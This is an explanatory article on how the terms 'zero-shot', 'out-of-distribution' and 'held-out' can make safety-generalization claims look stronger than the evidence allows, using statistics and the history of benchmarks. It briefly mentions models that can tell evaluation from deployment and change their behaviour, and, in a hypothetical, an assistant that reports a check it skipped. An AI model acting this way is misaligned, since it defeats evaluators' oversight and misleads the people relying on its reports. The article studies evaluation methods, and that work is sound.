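# How loose use of "zero-shot", "out-of-distribution" and "held-out" distorts claims that AI safety generalizes

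## What a test result says about data outside the test

In machine learning, generalization is how well a trained model performs on data that played no part in its training. Researchers use several terms to describe tests of generalization. *Held-out* data are data that the developers kept out of training. A *zero-shot* test usually gives the model a task without worked examples, though the term once meant something else. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different source than some reference dataset. In AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, researchers use these terms to support claims that a model that was honest or refused dangerous requests in one setting will do the same in others.

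When used loosely, "zero-shot", "out-of-distribution" and "held-out" each leave out something a reader needs to judge how hard the test was. This omission is a fault in the write-up and is not by itself evidence that the model failed to generalize. Fairly elementary statistics determine how much a test result can support, and they apply to language models too.

### Training sets, test sets and expected error

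In the simplest case, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph or a question, and returns an output. Developers fit it to a *training set*, a collection of examples that often include the right answer y. The *distribution* is the source of the examples, together with the probability of each one. *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2025), a university textbook, sets out the standard assumption that the training examples are independent of one another, and that they and the new cases the model is later used on all come from a single distribution, which is fixed but unknown.

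A *loss function* ℓ scores each output. In the commonest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but the choice depends on who will use the model. Seldin's example is a fire alarm, for which a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs the 2,000 kroner it takes to call out the brigade. The average loss over a distribution Q is the *expected error*:

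R_Q(f) = E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With the 0-or-1 loss, R_Q(f) is the probability that f gets a fresh example from Q wrong. The subscript is needed because a model's error rate is defined only for a particular distribution.

Error on the training set is a poor estimate of R_Q(f), because a flexible model can memorize the answers. Seldin imagines a rule that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. The rule can be right about every student in the training set. But if those students make up at most half of the student body, and the rule can only guess about the rest, its expected error is at least a quarter. Developers therefore use a *test set* of examples that they keep out of training and use only for measurement.

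### What an independent sample buys

Suppose the developers have finished the model and now collect n fresh examples, independently, from Q. The measured error rate will differ from R_Q(f) by luck, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how much. With probability at least 1 − δ,

| measured rate − R_Q(f) | ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 test items and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. If the measured error is 10%, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is therefore about 5.7% to 14.3%. The inequality holds regardless of how the model works or what shape Q has, so it applies to a huge neural network as well as to a rule of thumb. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

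Safety tests often look for rare failures, and a result of no failures means very little unless the reader knows the number of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 1,000 independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^1000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so if all 1,000 pass, the true rate is no higher than that at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this "rule of three" to tests that try to provoke harmful output. A clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts, is consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.57%. With 20 trials the limit is 13.9%, which *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports for its count of 0 events in 20 components.

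Even a 0.3% failure rate can mean many failures, with an expected 3,000 in a million conversations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation, multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, to turn test results into operational risk.

Both calculations rest on conditions that are easily violated, one of which is that the prompts are independent. Test writers tend to produce prompts in families of paraphrases, and a model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the others. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

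The model must also be fixed before anyone looks at its test score. Seldin stresses that calling some data a test set does not make it one. If a developer tries two methods and keeps whichever scores better on the test, the test data has been used for selection, and the winner's score is biased in its favour. A wider margin can account for this if the developer lists the candidates in advance. For the best of 100 models on 1,000 items, the margin grows from 4.3 points to 6.4.

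### When the data come from somewhere else

Even if all these conditions hold, the bounds apply only to Q, the distribution that supplied the test items. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses the example of a translation system that learns from United Nations documents. A test on other UN documents is in-distribution. When members of the public submit their own sentences, which may be shorter or more colloquial, the problem becomes out-of-distribution. Arjovsky uses this term for any statistical difference between the two sources. Seldin notes that the guarantees break down when there is such a difference.

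A model's failure rate on test data does not limit its failure rate in real use, as a small example from Kaur shows. Call the test distribution T and the distribution of real use D, and suppose the model f fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. Its failure rate on the test distribution, R_T(f), is then the share of T that lies in A, and its failure rate in real use, R_D(f), is the share of D that lies in A. Say A makes up 0.1% of T and 90% of D. A test of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of containing nothing from A, and the developers would then report no failures and an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for T, where the true rate is 0.1%, but the model fails on 90% of inputs in real use. A larger sample from T would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1%.

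In a thought experiment that Arjovsky discusses, a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts. It could get nearly all of them right by looking only at the landscape. New photographs from the same collection give little evidence of whether the network relies on the landscape or the animal's shape, because both rules give the same answer for almost every picture. A photograph of a cow on a beach is a better test because the two rules would give different answers.

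Drawing conclusions about D from results on T requires an assumption about how the two are related, and Arjovsky calls the problem unsolvable without one. One sufficient assumption is that no input is more than B times as probable in use as in the test. Then R_D(f) ≤ B × R_T(f), so with B = 10, a bound of 0.3% on the test becomes 3% in use. In the construction above, B is 900, which makes the bound useless. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses such ratios in a procedure for deciding when developers have tested an AI system long enough. Its guarantee allows the test tasks to differ from the tasks in use only if the ratio between the two distributions is known and bounded. The paper mentions beta testers, whose requests may differ from those of the general public. Developers who pick the test tasks themselves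 know the test distribution, but they would have to estimate what the public will ask next year.

Some methods try to predict a model's error on new data before anyone has labelled the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 of them, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well when the shift was a synthetic corruption of the images, but they generally failed on natural shifts, which are the kind a deployed system meets.

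### The stages of training a language model

A language model has several training sets, so "the same distribution" is more ambiguous for it than for the translator above, which has one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides training into two stages. *Pretraining* on large collections of text produces a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use, and *post-training* adapts it, for instance to follow instructions. Many developers now add a stage called *midtraining* between the two.

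*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes all three stages of training a family of open models in unusual detail. In pretraining, the largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Midtraining continued the same task on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Post-training began with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. It ended with *supervised fine-tuning*, or training on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. *Fine-tuning* in general means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller, narrower dataset.

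The stages of training have no sharp boundaries. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining. Data typical of one stage can also appear in another. The K2 Team included data in the style of supervised fine-tuning in pretraining and, in midtraining, added records of a model using tools. A task that is absent from the last stage of training can therefore still be familiar to the model. Some of the test questions may even be in the pretraining text, a problem known as contamination.

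Anyone who calls a test out-of-distribution has to name the *reference distribution*, the data the test is compared with. This might be the fine-tuning set or everything the model was trained on, and the same test can be out-of-distribution relative to one but not the other.

### What a safety claim has to specify

A safety generalization claim is a claim that a property a model showed in tests, such as honesty, will hold in use. To judge one, a reader needs to know the reference distribution, the test distribution, how the two differ, and which property the testers measured. The measured property is easy to overlook. In the terms used above, it is the loss function, and changing it changes the meaning of R_Q(f).

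In an invented example, a company fine-tunes an assistant for honesty on 20,000 medical chats, rewarding answers that admit uncertainty and make nothing up. It then runs four tests without worked examples in the prompt. The first uses 1,000 medical chats that the company set aside at random before training. The second uses 1,000 legal chats, the third uses 1,000 tasks in which the assistant works with tools such as a file system or a browser, and the fourth uses a sample of conversations with real users after release.

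| Test | "Held-out" is true because | "Zero-shot" is true because | "OOD" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medical chats | the company kept these chats out of fine-tuning | the prompts contain no worked examples | relative to the pretraining text, though not to the fine-tuning set |
| Legal chats | fine-tuning included no legal chats | the prompts contain no worked examples | relative to the fine-tuning set |
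| Tool-using tasks | fine-tuning included no tasks of this type | the prompts contain no worked examples | relative to the fine-tuning set, though perhaps not to midtraining |
| Real use | the conversations took place after training | most users give no worked examples | relative to the fine-tuning set, by an unknown amount |

The sentence "honesty generalized zero-shot to held-out, out-of-distribution data" could truthfully describe any row of this table, though the evidence differs greatly from row to row.

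The sampling bounds apply directly to the new medical chats. If the company finds no dishonest answer in 1,000, the rate of dishonest answers in medical chats of this kind is at most about 0.3%. That bound doesn't apply to legal chats. A clean result on the legal chats would give a separate 0.3% bound for legal chats like those in the test. It would also show that the behaviour carried over to one new subject while the format, a person asking and an assistant answering, stayed the same. Applying these results to tax questions would still be an extrapolation, though a better supported one than before.

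In the tool-using tasks, the property that needs testing changes. In a medical chat, the graders look for invented facts about drugs and diseases. An assistant working on files can be dishonest without inventing facts about the world, by reporting that it ran a check that it skipped. If the company's graders look only for invented facts, they will miss this, and the low rate they report will measure a different property from the one in the headline.

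Real use mixes all of these with requests that nobody thought to test, in proportions that change over time, and usually no grader is present. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluation methods often fail to predict real-world performance. One cause, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and may change their behaviour accordingly. For such a model, being tested is itself a difference between T and D, and adding more subjects to the test does not remove it.

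The company could report its legal result in enough detail for readers to judge it. It would say that it fine-tuned the assistant on 20,000 medical chats and tested it on 1,000 legal chats, that the subject changed but the format did not, that legal text was plentiful in pretraining, and that graders counted answers containing invented facts. This description is longer than "zero-shot OOD generalization", but it makes clear that the result doesn't establish how the assistant would perform on tool-using tasks.

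## How zero-shot moved from unseen classes to prompts without examples

The invented company's tests were "zero-shot" in the no-demonstration sense now usual for language models, because the prompts contained no worked examples. That definition doesn't restrict what the model saw in training. The older, unseen-class definition required the model to recognize classes for which it had no labelled training examples. A test can meet the newer definition and fail the older one, which is what matters for judging whether a model can deal with something unfamiliar.

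### Recognizing an animal from its description

The idea of zero-shot learning is older than the name. In slides from August 2006 titled *Generalizing to a zero-data task*, Larochelle, Bengio and Courville defined a zero-data task as one for which no training data are available. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) tried the approach on character recognition and on a ranking problem in drug discovery. They hoped it might lead to agents that attempt a problem from its specification, with very few examples or none.

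A model with no examples of a class needs some other source of information about it, and in the early work this was a description. In 2009 Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, set out a classifier with two stages. The first stage, S, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts a list of properties. The second, L, looks up the class whose description best matches that list. The whole classifier is

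H(x) = L(S(x))

Only S needs training images, and those images can show other classes. L needs a table of descriptions, which may cover many more classes than the images do.

Their example uses five yes-or-no properties of animals: furry, has a tail, can breathe underwater, carnivorous and slow. A dog is then 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. To show how the lookup works, we can add three more animals to the table and assume that S has learned the five properties from labelled photographs of many species, but never from a photograph of a dog. When S is given its first photograph of a dog, it gets four properties right but wrongly classifies the dog as slow, so its output is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

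| Animal | Furry | Tail | Breathes underwater | Carnivorous | Slow | Mismatches with the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tortoise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The dog has the fewest mismatches, so the classifier outputs "dog" despite the mistake. If S had instead got only "carnivorous" wrong, its output would have matched the rabbit exactly. The number of mistakes the method can tolerate depends on how far a class lies from its neighbours in the table, and Palatucci and colleagues used this distance to derive a bound on the probability of success. A real system would need more than five properties, since these five would describe a cat and a dog identically.

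In the experiment, nine people each thought about 60 words while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained the classifier on the scans for 58 of the words, then had it match the remaining two scans to the remaining two words. Using descriptions of the words built from people's answers to 218 questions, such as whether one can hold the object, it matched them correctly 80.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

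In the same year, *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) applied a similar method to photographs. It introduced Animals with Attributes, a dataset of over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 properties for each kind. To test recognition of new classes, it specified that the training and test classes must be disjoint. The standard version uses 40 of the animals for training and the other 10 for testing. The leopard is one of the 10, so a model may be given the information that a leopard has spots, but it may not train on pictures labelled "leopard".

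### Test classes in the pretraining data

The rule is simple to check when there is one training set, but by the mid-2010s there were usually two. Researchers passed each photograph through a neural network already trained to classify ImageNet 1K, a collection of 1,000 classes with about 1,000 images each. They then trained their zero-shot method on the network's internal representations of the photographs, called *features*. They kept the test animals out of this second round of training, but many did not check whether the first round had included them.

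Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, checked whether benchmark test classes also appeared in ImageNet, the feature network's training data. They argued that training the feature network is part of training the model, so its data should contain none of the test classes either. In Animals with Attributes, 6 of the 10 test animals were ImageNet classes: the chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. The feature network had therefore trained on labelled pictures of animals that the benchmark treated as unseen. The overlap was 7 of 12 test classes in aPY (a small set of everyday objects and animals), 6 of 72 in SUN (scenes) and 1 of 50 in CUB (birds). Every method they tried was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others.

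They then drew up new splits with no ImageNet classes in the test and ran ten methods on both versions.

| Dataset | Overlapping test classes | ALE, old split | ALE, new split | SYNC, old split | SYNC, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes | 6 of 10 | 78.6% | 59.9% | 72.2% | 54.0% |
| aPY | 7 of 12 | 30.9% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | 59.1% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 56.3% |
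| CUB | 1 of 50 | 53.2% | 54.9% | 54.1% | 55.6% |

On Animals with Attributes, all ten methods lost between 9 and 20 points of accuracy. An extended version of the audit, *Zero-Shot Learning – A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2017), added a method called SAE, whose accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.0%. Results changed little where the overlap was small. The order of the ten methods also changed. SYNC had the best average rank on the old splits and ALE had the best on the new ones, so the overlap had affected which ideas looked promising.

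The drop doesn't measure the overlap alone, because the new splits also test different classes, and some classes are harder than others. This probably explains why several methods did better on the new version of aPY. Xian and colleagues found a cleaner comparison when they couldn't match the published result for SYNC on SUN, 62.8%, using ImageNet features. They learned from SYNC's developers that the published result used features from a network pretrained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes that shares classes with SUN's test set. With ImageNet features, the same method scored 59.1% on the same test classes.

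Other researchers accepted the correction quickly. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reported high scores on the older splits for completeness but called them "inconclusive in the strictest definition of zero-shot learning". *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) treated the overlap as a violation of the zero-shot rule. The problem also arose in video, and *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) proposed test actions that resemble nothing in the pretraining data in name or appearance. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Zero-Shot Learning* page, the corrected image splits needed a second version to fix an error, but the fix made no significant difference to the results.

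Disjoint classes still don't guarantee a hard test, partly because the standard set-up lets a model choose only among the unseen classes. Xian and colleagues also let their models answer with the training classes, as a real user would need. On the test animals in the Animals with Attributes dataset, the accuracy of a method called SSE fell from 60.1% to 7.0%. The accuracy of another method, DAP, fell from 44.1% to zero because it always named an animal from the training set.

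Another reason is that an unseen class can be very closely related to a seen one. In *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019) imagine a model trained on horses and television monitors that must sort pictures of zebras and laptops. It can label everything horse-like a zebra and everything monitor-like a laptop, without using any description of stripes or keyboards. They built this shortcut for the standard ImageNet benchmark, where the test classes nearest to training are direct parents or children of training classes in a hierarchy of concepts. The shortcut scored 20.27%, more than twice the best of the six older methods they compared it with. On a benchmark they rebuilt with test classes less close to the training classes, it scored 1.2%, while the better real methods reached about 14%.

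The same benchmark also understated models' accuracy. Some of its classes included others, and it counted "raptor" as a wrong answer for a picture labeled with a specific family of raptors. Hascoet and colleagues estimated that a model with a reported accuracy of 21.8% was right between 27.8% and 40.4% of the time.

### Language models and CLIP

While computer vision researchers were tightening the rule, language researchers began using "zero-shot" differently. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces the change from 2018, when Liu and colleagues noticed that a model they had trained to write Wikipedia articles could also transliterate names between languages, a task nobody had set it. The paper on GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, reported a side experiment in which the model's performance on tasks without supervised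 training rose steadily during pretraining. The GPT-2 paper of 2019 focused entirely on this kind of "zero-shot transfer". "Zero-shot" now referred to new tasks, such as translation or answering questions, and a test qualified if nobody had fine-tuned the model for the task.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined "zero-shot" in a way that many papers now follow. They tested GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, without changing it between tasks. They found "zero-shot transfer" ambiguous because earlier work had used it for tests with no further training, even when the prompt contained worked examples. They therefore classified tests by the number of examples in the prompt. A few-shot prompt has as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100, a one-shot prompt has one, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in ordinary language.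 On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns a new task when it reads the prompt or recognizes a pattern from training. In their English-to-French example, a prompt that asks for a translation and gives no sample translations is zero-shot by their definition, even if the training text was full of English sentences with French versions beside them. They treated contamination as a separate problem and looked for it.

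Radford and colleagues' CLIP paper brought the newer usage back to images. CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph with a sentence for each possible class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the closest. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. A well-known network that had trained on those images did about as well.

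Radford and colleagues acknowledge that "zero-shot" in computer vision usually means generalization to unseen categories, and say they use it "in a broader sense", for generalization to unseen datasets. They meant unseen datasets as a stand-in for unseen tasks, the aim they attribute to Larochelle's 2008 paper. But they add that datasets like CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of everyday objects, don't correspond to any clear real task. They say success on those datasets is more a measure of robustness to a change in the source of the pictures than of the ability to learn new tasks.

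The categories were not unseen. To collect the training pairs, the developers searched for text containing any of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. According to a footnote, the terms included every entry in WordNet, the dictionary of concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes, so the names of the test classes were among them. Radford and colleagues also suspected that CLIP did better on some datasets than on others mainly because its training data contained different amounts of "per-task supervision".

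### What "zero" counts

"Zero-shot" can now mean that a model had no labelled examples of the class in training, no training on the test's own dataset, or no demonstrations in the prompt.

| Test | Labelled or captioned examples of the test classes | Training on the same dataset | Demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes, old split | labelled images for 6 of the 10 classes | yes, on its other 40 animals | does not apply |
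| Animals with Attributes, new split | none | yes, on its other 40 animals | does not apply |
| CLIP on ImageNet | captioned images, with the class names among the search terms | none | none |
| GPT-3 on TriviaQA, zero-shot | left open by the definition | no fine-tuning | none |

The newer usage is stricter in one respect, because it tests a model on images from a collection it wasn't trained on. CLIP was tested this way, although the classes were familiar. The early classifiers were tested on new classes, but the pictures came from the same collection as their training data and shared its photographic style, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

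A photograph of a dog captioned "my dog on the beach" teaches a model much the same thing as one labelled "dog", although captions are noisier than labels. CLIP's defenders can still say that it had no *labelled* examples, because no annotator assigned its web captions. *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the similarity between captions and labels to train one model on both, by turning each label into a short text.

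Their results include an unusually direct measurement of how much it helps to train on the test classes. They trained one model on the roughly 21,000 ImageNet classes that remained after they removed the 1,000 used for testing. They trained another on the full collection, including those 1,000. They report both scores in the same column, under the heading "zero-shot".

| Training data | "Zero-shot" accuracy on the 1,000 classes | Average "zero-shot" accuracy on 14 other datasets |
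|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without the 1,000 test classes | 28.5% | 37.8% |
| ImageNet with them | 66.8% | 38.9% |

The additional pictures hardly helped on the other 14 datasets, so they mainly taught the model the classes in the test. In the second row, the model had trained on labelled images of those classes from the same collection, so "zero-shot" meant only that it was given no examples at the moment of use. The 28.5% in the first row is still real success on classes the model had no labelled images of, since guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Some of that success may come from close relatives of the kind Hascoet and colleagues worried about.

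### How often the training data contained the concept

CLIP's developers could say which terms they had searched for, but not how much the model's accuracy on each class depended on the images they found. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this across many models in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tasks: 17 in classification, 2 in matching images with text, and 8 in generating images from prompts. A concept was a class name, such as "goldfish", or a noun from a test caption or prompt. They then estimated how often each concept occurred in five pretraining datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs.

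The researchers searched the captions for each concept, used a separate model to tag what the images showed, and counted an image-caption pair only when the concept appeared in both. Captions alone would have given a poor count, because the text beside a web image often doesn't mention what is in it. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and the caption had no concept in common.

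They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, of which 10 were versions of CLIP and 24 generated images. After grouping concepts of similar frequency and averaging within each group, they found roughly a straight line when they plotted performance against the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples of the concept)

Each tenfold increase in example pictures adds the same amount, b, to accuracy. If b were 10 points, then starting from 100 pictures, the first 10-point gain would take 900 more, the next another 9,000, and the one after that another 90,000. "Exponential data" in the title refers to this growth. The pattern held across different architectures, training sets, ways of writing the prompt and measures of performance, though some plots dipped slightly for the most common concepts.

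The apparent effect of frequency could come from similarity to the test images, since a dataset with many pictures of goldfish probably also has more that closely resemble the goldfish in the test. To rule this out, Udandarao and colleagues took a set of 200 million pairs, removed the 50 million most similar to the test images, and studied models trained on the rest. Overall accuracy fell sharply, but models still did better on concepts with more training examples, following the same kind of line. They found the same pattern in models trained only on 30 million artificial images and captions, with a very different mix of concepts.

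These controls make near-copies an unlikely explanation for the whole trend. But the researchers did not vary a single concept's frequency while holding everything else fixed, so other explanations remain possible. Common things may also be easier to recognize, or people may caption them more consistently. Yang and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by adding or removing a block of classes, and their results point in the same direction.

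More than two thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the datasets, and concepts that were rare in one of the five datasets tended to be rare in the others. The researchers built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 versions of CLIP that they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

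Udandarao and colleagues conclude that the reported performance of such models "does not constitute 'zero-shot' generalization". That follows from the counts alone if "zero-shot" refers to unseen classes, because the models had seen the concepts. But the models might still recognize a concept they had never seen. The fitted line has no value for a concept with no examples, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The 28.5% in Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that performance on unseen concepts can be well above chance.

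### What a zero-shot score can tell a reader

There is a good case for keeping the newer meaning. Most people who use a language model type a request and give no examples, so zero-shot tests resemble the way they use it. Brown and colleagues call the setting the most convenient and, for some tasks, the closest to how people work. They add that a model without task-specific fine-tuning has less opportunity to pick up the quirks of one narrow dataset. Radford and colleagues found some evidence for this in images, where CLIP was much more robust to changes in the pictures than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Someone choosing a model to sort photographs also has no reason to mind if its training data included the same kinds of objects.

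A zero-shot score in the no-demonstration sense does not show that the model coped with something new to it. Suppose a developer reports that a model refuses requests for help with weapons "zero-shot". In this sense, the term means that the test prompts contained no sample refusals. Post-training may still have rewarded the model for refusing thousands of similar requests. The result would then be good evidence about requests of that kind, but weak evidence about dangers nobody had thought to include. To claim that the model coped with something new, the developer would need to do what Xian and colleagues did with ImageNet and check every stage of training for the tested requests.

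A low zero-shot score can understate what a model can do. Brown and colleagues warn that the setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because an instruction may leave the expected format unclear even to a person. GPT-3 scored almost seven points higher on TriviaQA when the prompt included demonstrations, with no change to the model. If a safety team asks a model for help with a dangerous task, gives no examples and gets a useless answer, a user who adds a few examples to the prompt may still get a better answer.

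## Out-of-distribution relative to which data, and different in what way

A prompt without worked examples can still ask for something the model practised thousands of times in training. The label "out-of-distribution" looks more informative, because it compares the test with a body of data. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition in symbols. A test is OOD when

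P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_deploy(X, Y)

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the right answers, and the right-hand side can be the distribution of a test as well as of real use. The paper points out that the label doesn't identify what changed. An OOD test of a robot might start it in a different room, give it a different camera, make the floor slippery or reward it for something else.

### A definition that almost any test meets

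Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data without realizing that the progress holds only in limited cases.

Under this definition, even a tiny difference in the data makes a test out-of-distribution. Take the invented company from earlier, which fine-tuned an assistant on 20,000 medical chats. If 4.0% of those chats were about asthma and 4.1% of next month's are, the two distributions differ, so a test on next month's chats is out-of-distribution. A test in which the assistant runs a hospital's computer network is also out-of-distribution.

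A reader mostly wants to know how much the error rate changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats this as a separate term, the price of changing distributions. If P is the training distribution and Q the new one, we can write

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

We can't infer the size of Δ from the fact that P and Q differ, and Δ can even be negative. If next month's patients ask easier questions, the assistant will make fewer mistakes on the "OOD" chats than on the familiar ones.

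It also matters whether the test contains the same inputs in new proportions or inputs absent from training. Changed proportions are easier to handle, because the earlier bound applies as long as no input becomes more than B times as probable. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses a looser condition, which ignores kinds of input that make up less than, say, 1% of the test. But if 2% of the test consists of legal chats and the training distribution has none, neither condition holds and the guarantee no longer applies. The paper acknowledges that most cases of practical interest may be like this.

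Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and offer a template for describing the scope of a shift. The table explains each type and gives an example from other work. The altered and computer-generated pictures come from a benchmark that Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues introduced in *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023). The hospital example is from *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), and the dinosaur is from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022).

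| Type | Source of the test data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | existing data after some alteration | ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise or snow |
| Related | a similar source | medical images from a hospital with different patients and procedures |
| Complement | whatever lies outside the training classes | a picture of a dinosaur, for a model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 |
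| Synthetic | artificial construction | pictures of ImageNet's classes made by an image generator |

### Inputs to get right and inputs to flag

Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe two ways of making a system reliable. OOD robustness, or OOD generalization, means staying accurate on shifted data. For example, a good classifier should still label a blurred picture of a dog as a dog. OOD detection means recognizing a problematic input so that the system can, for instance, ask a person to step in. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no correct label for a dinosaur, so the most useful thing it can do is flag the picture.

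Researchers in these two areas often use "out-of-distribution" for different data. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detection takes it to mean outside the training labels, a difference known as *semantic shift*. Work on generalization often concerns *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, writes this as

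p_train(y | x) = p_ood(y | x), but p_train(x) ≠ p_ood(x)

The two kinds of shift call for opposite behaviour. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) combines them in one task, where a system must correctly classify pictures of known classes from a new domain and reject pictures of unknown classes. A system can't do both by flagging everything unusual or by always giving its best guess.

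Whether a difference matters also depends on the task. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a familiar object against a new background. The survey argues that this picture should count as OOD if the model's job is to classify the scene, but not if its job is to name the object.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined". They write that early work tried to detect new classes, while some recent work argues for detecting failures, whatever their cause. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* considers defining OOD by failure, so that a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a fixed threshold. This definition is unambiguous once someone has chosen the threshold. But the same images could then be OOD for one model and not for another, and no model could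 generalize well to OOD data, because doing well would make the data in-distribution.

A detector that works on one kind of shift may be useless on another. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used ImageNet as the reference distribution and assembled 12 datasets covering five kinds of shift. They measured how often each detector scored a random shifted picture as stranger than a random unshifted one, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows results for three of the detectors on one network, a vision transformer. The ensemble is their own combination of several detection scores.

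| Detector | New classes | Adversarial changes | Generated pictures | Corruptions | Several classes in one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96% | 57% | 61% | 80% | 68% |
| MDS, all layers | 89% | 86% | 72% | 96% | 26% |
| Ensemble | 95% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 73% |

Adversarial changes are small alterations computed to make the model fail. ViM detects new classes very well but barely beats guessing at detecting adversarial changes. A paper that tested it only on new classes could accurately report 96% for "OOD detection".

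The last column covers pictures in which every object is familiar. Guille-Escuret and colleagues imagine a system that screens for dangerous objects and receives a picture of a knife and a hat. If it labels only the hat, it will pass the picture as safe. The MDS detector did worse than guessing on such pictures because it tended to rate them as more ordinary than in-distribution pictures.

One reason for such failures may be that detectors often rely on a classifier trained for a different task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained only to tell cats from dogs can't be expected to recognize a picture of neither. The model learns the features that separate cats from dogs, and it may be confident about a picture of something else that has those features. The paper distinguishes whether an input is OOD from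 whether the classifier is uncertain about it and whether it lies far from the training data in the classifier's internal representation.

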